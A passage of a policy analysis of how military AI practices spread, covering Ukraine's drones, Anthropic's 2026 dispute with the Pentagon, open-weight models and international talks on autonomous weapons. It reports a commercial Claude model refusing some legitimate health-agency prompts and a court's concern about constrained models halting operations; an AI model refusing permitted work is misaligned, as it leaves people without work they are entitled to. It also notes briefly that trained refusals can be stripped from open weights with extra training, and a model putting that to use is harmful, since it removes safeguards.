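Militaries also copy forces that have done well in war, often without their help. Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in 2020 made the Turkish TB2 drone famous, and its manufacturer has since signed contracts with more than 30 countries. Ukraine used the TB2 successfully in the first weeks of the Russian invasion, but Russian air defences then made it much less useful. Many buyers had bought a weapon that worked best against an enemy without strong air defences.

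Other militaries now want to learn from Ukraine more than from any other force. After Russian drones flew into Poland in September 2025, Poland and Ukraine agreed to train together on drones, which meant a NATO member was learning from a country outside the alliance. Ukraine's authority comes from recent experience rather than size, which counts against the idea that the dominant military sets the standard.

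Other militaries can see only part of Ukraine's methods, however. Drone units publish videos of their hits, but they have little reason to publish misses, targets a pilot decided not to attack, or strikes on the wrong vehicle. A foreign officer who studies the videos will learn how to attack a tank but very little about how to avoid hitting a civilian car.

Some Ukrainian practices that would appeal to other militaries could also improve safety. Ukrainian units earn points for strikes they can prove on video and spend them on new drones. The system is meant to reward success, but a military that already collects and checks video of its strikes could also use it to count mistakes. It would need to reward units for reporting errors as well as for hits, since they probably won't report errors if they earn nothing for doing so.

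Nobody controls which practices spread this way. Ukraine cannot require Poland to copy its caution along with its tactics, and Ukraine's habit of withdrawing equipment only after something goes wrong could spread just as easily. A military that adopted that habit in peacetime would take on the risk without the quick feedback that makes it tolerable in Ukraine.

### Suppliers: terms of use and the Anthropic dispute

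Private companies can attach conditions to their software, and a military that buys it has to accept them or negotiate. In February 2023, SpaceX's president said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using its Starlink satellite service to control attack drones. SpaceX had this much control because it runs the network. A company that hands over a copy of an AI model has much less, as Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon showed.

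American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed many uses that its commercial terms did not, including offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted these prohibitions at first. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

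The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but the two prohibitions. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

#### What each side argued

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

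The Pentagon held that a company should have no veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, its research chief, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. Anthropic could see such a call as a way to be flexible, but an officer in the middle of a battle would understandably not want to make it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier reserving control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty that the military should not have to accept.

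Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second implies that it is essential. Amodei refused on 26 February.

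#### The ban and the courts

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and he formalized the supply-chain designation in early March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a draft contract.

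Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had made two designations, which rest on different laws, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). A California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active war.

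The ban was applied unevenly. In mid-July the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September, but within a month it told them they could ignore the instruction for now. A New York Times story, *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), also reported that the National Security Agency was still using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, to look for weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems.

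On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it, and she struck down the designation before her, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. But *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported a week later that the Pentagon's blacklist was still in place, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department had almost finished replacing Claude on its classified systems.

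On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 20 November Morse predicted that the court probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

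There appears to have been no decision on that request by early December. The surviving designation therefore lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its purchases, while Lin's ruling removed the wider bans. Even if Anthropic wins the appeal, it might not get its military work back, because Lin, too, accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

#### A limit that the supplier could not enforce

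Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions. Lin found that the company could not see what military users typed, and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Anthropic was relying on the military's promise to follow the terms, and might never have known if a unit broke them.

That finding weakens the claim that Anthropic could sabotage an operation, and the government backed away from the claim in court. But the finding does not fully answer Katsas's concern, because developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, and Anthropic and its partners then worked to fix the problem. A trained refusal is a better safeguard than a contract because it works even when the supplier can't see the user,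 but it can also block a legitimate task at a bad moment. The Pentagon can test a model for such refusals before using it.

Anthropic's leverage came from being hard to replace in Maven. The Pentagon now has eight approved suppliers for its most secret networks, so the next supplier to insist on a limit will have less. It will also know what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

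The Pentagon may set the standard for its AI suppliers. If every American AI company has to accept "any lawful use" to sell to it, allied governments can reasonably ask for the same terms. The limits on military use would then depend on each country's laws and on how seriously its military takes them.

#### Open-weight models

A military that downloads an open-weight model does not need the developer's continued cooperation. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence chatbot on one of them. Meta said the use was unauthorized but had no way to take the model back. Within days, it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

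Trained refusals last a little longer than licence terms, since they come with the model. But anyone who has the weights can often remove the refusals with a modest amount of extra training. Government checks may not help much either. In August 2026 the Trump administration told leading American developers that it would review their new models for dangerous abilities, but the New York Times reported that open models, including many Chinese ones, were exempt.

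Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If so, a supplier's refusal may set a military back by about that long, which is less than the six months Trump allowed for replacing Claude. The delay could be longer for a country that lacks the computers to run a large model, or for one like the United States that does not trust Chinese models with secret work. Suppliers' terms will therefore have the most effect on militaries that want the newest model and can get it from only a few companies.

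### What travels easily and what does not

Safety practices spread most easily when other militaries can see them, can afford them and fight better because of them. The angled deck on aircraft carriers met all three conditions. A coded lock on a nuclear bomb doesn't help win a battle, but the idea was easy to announce, and every nuclear power has its own reasons to fear a rogue officer. For military AI, the practices most likely to spread probably include a screen that shows why the software proposed a target, or a drone that aborts its attack when it loses track of its target. Commanders would want these even without the safety benefit, because they also keep weapons from being wasted.

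Slow testing has none of these advantages. It delays a system, costs money and produces reports that militaries keep secret because they list the system's faults. Internal review is just as hard to copy. Another country can read Directive 3000.09 and create its own committee of senior officials, but the Pentagon keeps its reviews secret, so the new committee would have little of the American experience to draw on.

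How much the first adopter influences other militaries therefore depends on the practice. They will adopt its weapons and software more reliably than its safety precautions. A developer can narrow this gap by building some precautions into the product. Targeting software, for example, could log how carefully people review its targets. A military that bought the software would get the log without having to invent the practice. The buyer could still turn off the logging or ignore the log, as the US Air Force may have done with its locks.

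## What governments have agreed about military AI

Governments can also put safety practices in writing and ask one another to accept them. Since 2023 they have produced an American-led declaration, three summit texts, several UN resolutions and an agreed outline of rules for autonomous weapons. None is legally binding. The United States based the declaration on its own practice, while medium-sized states such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Austria led the work on most of the other texts. The leading adopters could still weaken any text that needed everyone's consent.

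| Instrument | Date | Support | What states promised | Binding? | Did the leading adopters join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | February 2023, revised that November | Nearly 60 states by late 2024 | Ten measures, including legal review, testing and a way to switch systems off | No | United States yes; China and Russia no |
| Call to Action, The Hague summit | February 2023 | About 60 states | To use military AI responsibly | No | United States and China yes; Russia no |
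| Blueprint for Action, Seoul summit | September 2024 | About 60 states | More detailed principles, including human control over nuclear use | No | United States yes; China and Russia no |
| A Coruña summit text | February 2026 | 35 of 85 states attending | 20 principles, including human responsibility and testing | No | United States and China no |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Two states | Human control over the decision to use them | No | Both |
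| UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | Yearly since 2023 | 152 to 166 states in favour | Further talks and, in 2026, a call to negotiate | No | United States for, then against; Russia against; China abstained |
| Decision of the Geneva review conference | November 2026 | Consensus of 128 states | To draft an instrument by 2028 | Left open | Yes, after weakening it |

### An American text and three summits

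The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, and the United States announced its declaration at the first one. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the declaration consisted of non-binding "best practices" based on Pentagon policies. Signing therefore required very little change from the Pentagon, while a country that did not already review its weapons or train operators to question software would have had to start. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States removed this in the November revision.

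China and the United States both endorsed the call at The Hague, but China declined to endorse the Seoul text in 2024. The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, aimed to move on to practical measures, according to SEPOS, the Swiss government's security-policy secretariat. Reuters reported in February 2026 that only 35 of the 85 countries there signed, including Ukraine but not the United States or China.

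The texts had become more detailed, so both countries may have objected to the content. For the United States, the change of government in 2025 is at least as good an explanation.

### Votes at the United Nations

At about the same time, the United States changed its votes on the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. It supported them in 2023 and 2024, then opposed them in 2025 and 2026. Its pace of adopting military AI had not suddenly changed, so its place in the competition can't explain the new votes.

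The United States already opposed a treaty in 2021, when an American official rejected a binding agreement, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots*. The Biden administration kept that position even while it voted for the resolutions.

In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee called for negotiations on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against and China abstained. The vote overstates support for a treaty, because the committee called for "an instrument", which need not be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted far fewer states in favour of binding rules.

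Most of these votes concern autonomous weapons, although militaries use AI more widely for decision support. In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea led a separate resolution on military AI in general. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2025) warns that states may be missing a chance to connect the two discussions.

### What the Geneva conference decided

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 members include all the major military powers (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

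A group of government experts has discussed the subject since 2017. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, told the group that its draft was good enough to begin negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 countries agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month the group adopted its report by consensus, despite late American and Russian opposition.

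The report covers autonomous weapons but not attacks in which a person chose the specific target and timing. That probably excludes most of Ukraine's guided drones, as well as targeting software such as Maven.

States agreed in the report to limit the kinds of target, the area and the duration of an autonomous attack, and to keep the ability to stop the weapon where feasible. They also agreed that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had recommended similar limits on targets, area and duration in 2021, and Directive 3000.09 already required American weapons to stay within a set time and area. The consensus thus included outside ideas that the leading militaries could accept. The ICRC also wanted bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, but the group could not agree on either.

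The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Members arrived with very different plans.

| Plan | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
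| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 days a year |

According to 日本時事新聞, which cites the final document as adopted, the experts will set out how the law of war applies to these weapons, suggest ways to implement it and consider whether the law needs further development. Their 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the text, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The CCW had previously asked them only for "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025), so drafting the instrument itself is some progress. But they will have only 20 days of meetings over two years, and the seven states wanted more than that for 2027 alone. Any member can still block the recommendation in 2028.

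Members spent much of the last night arguing over single words. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a plan to negotiate a protocol became a plan for a "framework protocol", then for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Under the draft at about 2 a.m., the experts would still "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 the draft had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

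Løvold favours a treaty and blames both countries. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) supports the main points. It reports hours of dispute over a few words and Russian procedural objections that forced formal meetings to be cancelled. The conference's Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement, while the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

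### Why a leader might want rules or refuse them

A leading military may want rules that match what it already does, because it would have to change little while others adapted. The Political Declaration fits this motive, and so does a 2024 proposal that the United States and nine allies, including Britain, Japan and Poland, made to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, they offered draft articles with prohibitions "on the basis of international humanitarian law". The prohibitions would therefore mostly have restated existing duties.

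But if the United States had mainly wanted to restrain its rivals, it would presumably have preferred a text that bound them. Instead, it chose a voluntary declaration that neither China nor Russia signed. The declaration did more to align allies than to restrain rivals, and it gave American diplomats an alternative to offer when other states called for a treaty.

A leading country can also refuse binding rules so that it stays free to change its methods. In a working paper for the November conference, the United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and use it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. President Trump has told the Pentagon to review Directive 3000.09 every year, so his government has little reason to turn the current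 version into a treaty. In 2023, American officials also feared that a treaty would restrict only the countries that obeyed it.

This motive explains the October 2026 vote fairly well. The United States, Russia and Israel have all used AI heavily in war, and all three voted against. Belarus and North Korea are not known as leading adopters, but both are close to Russia.

Ukraine has adopted AI quickly and signed the A Coruña text, but it abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution, as did Poland and the three Baltic states. All five are fighting Russia or fear it, and several have also left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The threat from Russia seems to explain their votes better than their speed of AI adoption does.

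A CCW protocol would have bound the United States and Russia only if they joined it, but their effort to prevent one suggests that they expected it to affect them anyway. American allies might have joined and refused to take part in some operations, for example, or the weapons might have acquired a bad reputation. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is encouraging, since 111 states have joined and it banned the weapon before anyone used it in war. But armies gave up very little by accepting it, and they would give up much more by accepting a protocol on autonomous drones.

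### Do slower adopters want bans?

A country that can't build a weapon soon gives up little by supporting a ban, and the ban could stop a richer rival from getting ahead. Pakistan was an early supporter of a ban and has proposed a legal instrument to the expert group. India, its larger rival, voted against the 2023 resolution. This is consistent with slower adopters using bans to hold back stronger neighbours, though one pair of rivals is weak evidence.

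The seven states behind the one-year plan fit this pattern less well. None is a leading adopter of military AI, but Austria and Ireland have long supported disarmament, and Panama has no army. They may sincerely want to protect civilians and also have little to lose.

China has supported only a limited ban on autonomous weapons, although a strong one should appeal to it if its military is behind. In 2018 it said it supported banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development. Under its later definition, a weapon is unacceptable only if it is impossible to switch off and indiscriminate in its effects, and few commanders would want such a weapon. This definition and China's abstentions let it express support for a ban while keeping most of its options.

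### What Washington and Beijing have said about human control

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision. It did not cover the systems that warn a president of an attack, where a software error could be just as dangerous. The Seoul text, which China had declined to endorse two months earlier, also covered actions that inform a nuclear decision.

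Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account, as Catherine Thorbecke quoted it in December, said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

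Bessent may have described a real understanding between the two leaders, or made a general remark sound more specific than it was. Even if his account is accurate, "involved" could mean that someone approves each target or that someone switched the weapon on an hour earlier. The Pentagon could probably accept the second meaning without changing Directive 3000.09. Without a written text, neither side can point to a particular act as a violation.

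### Checking a rule about software

Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors can count bombers, but neither method can show how much a drone's software does on its own. Even if a military let inspectors read the code, it could load a different version after they left.

In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed tamper-proof records of attacks as a partial solution. A military would record what the operator saw and ordered, then calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. It would give the hash to an international body and keep the record secret. If another country later accused the military of letting a machine choose a target, the military could release the record of that attack for inspectors to check against the hash.

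This would make it hard to change the account of events afterwards. It would not expose an attack that the military never recorded, or show whether an operator who pressed "approve" had thought about the decision.

Hardware sometimes provides better evidence, as the missing communications equipment in Russia's V2U drones did. If a rule required every armed drone to carry a radio link, inspectors could check for the link, but they could not prove that anyone used it.

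### Incident channels and notice of tests

Some agreements can reduce the danger without requiring countries to verify each other's code. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft that met at close range, and officers from both sides met regularly to discuss incidents. In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Such an agreement might, for instance, require uncrewed ships to signal that they are under computer control and to keep a minimum distance from other vessels.

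Advance notice of tests also has a precedent. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the planned launch and impact areas. A military testing a drone swarm near a rival's coast could announce the place and time without revealing how the swarm works. The rival would then be less likely to mistake the test for an attack.

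Brazil suggested to the expert group that a standard for ethically driven robotics could be a basis for confidence-building measures, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. A common vocabulary would help if, for example, two navies had to agree on what counted as a malfunction.

Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. If the channel covers military accidents, an officer could use it to explain that a drone had crossed a border because of a fault. The call would come too late to stop a fast-moving machine, but it might prevent retaliation. The other side would also have to answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.
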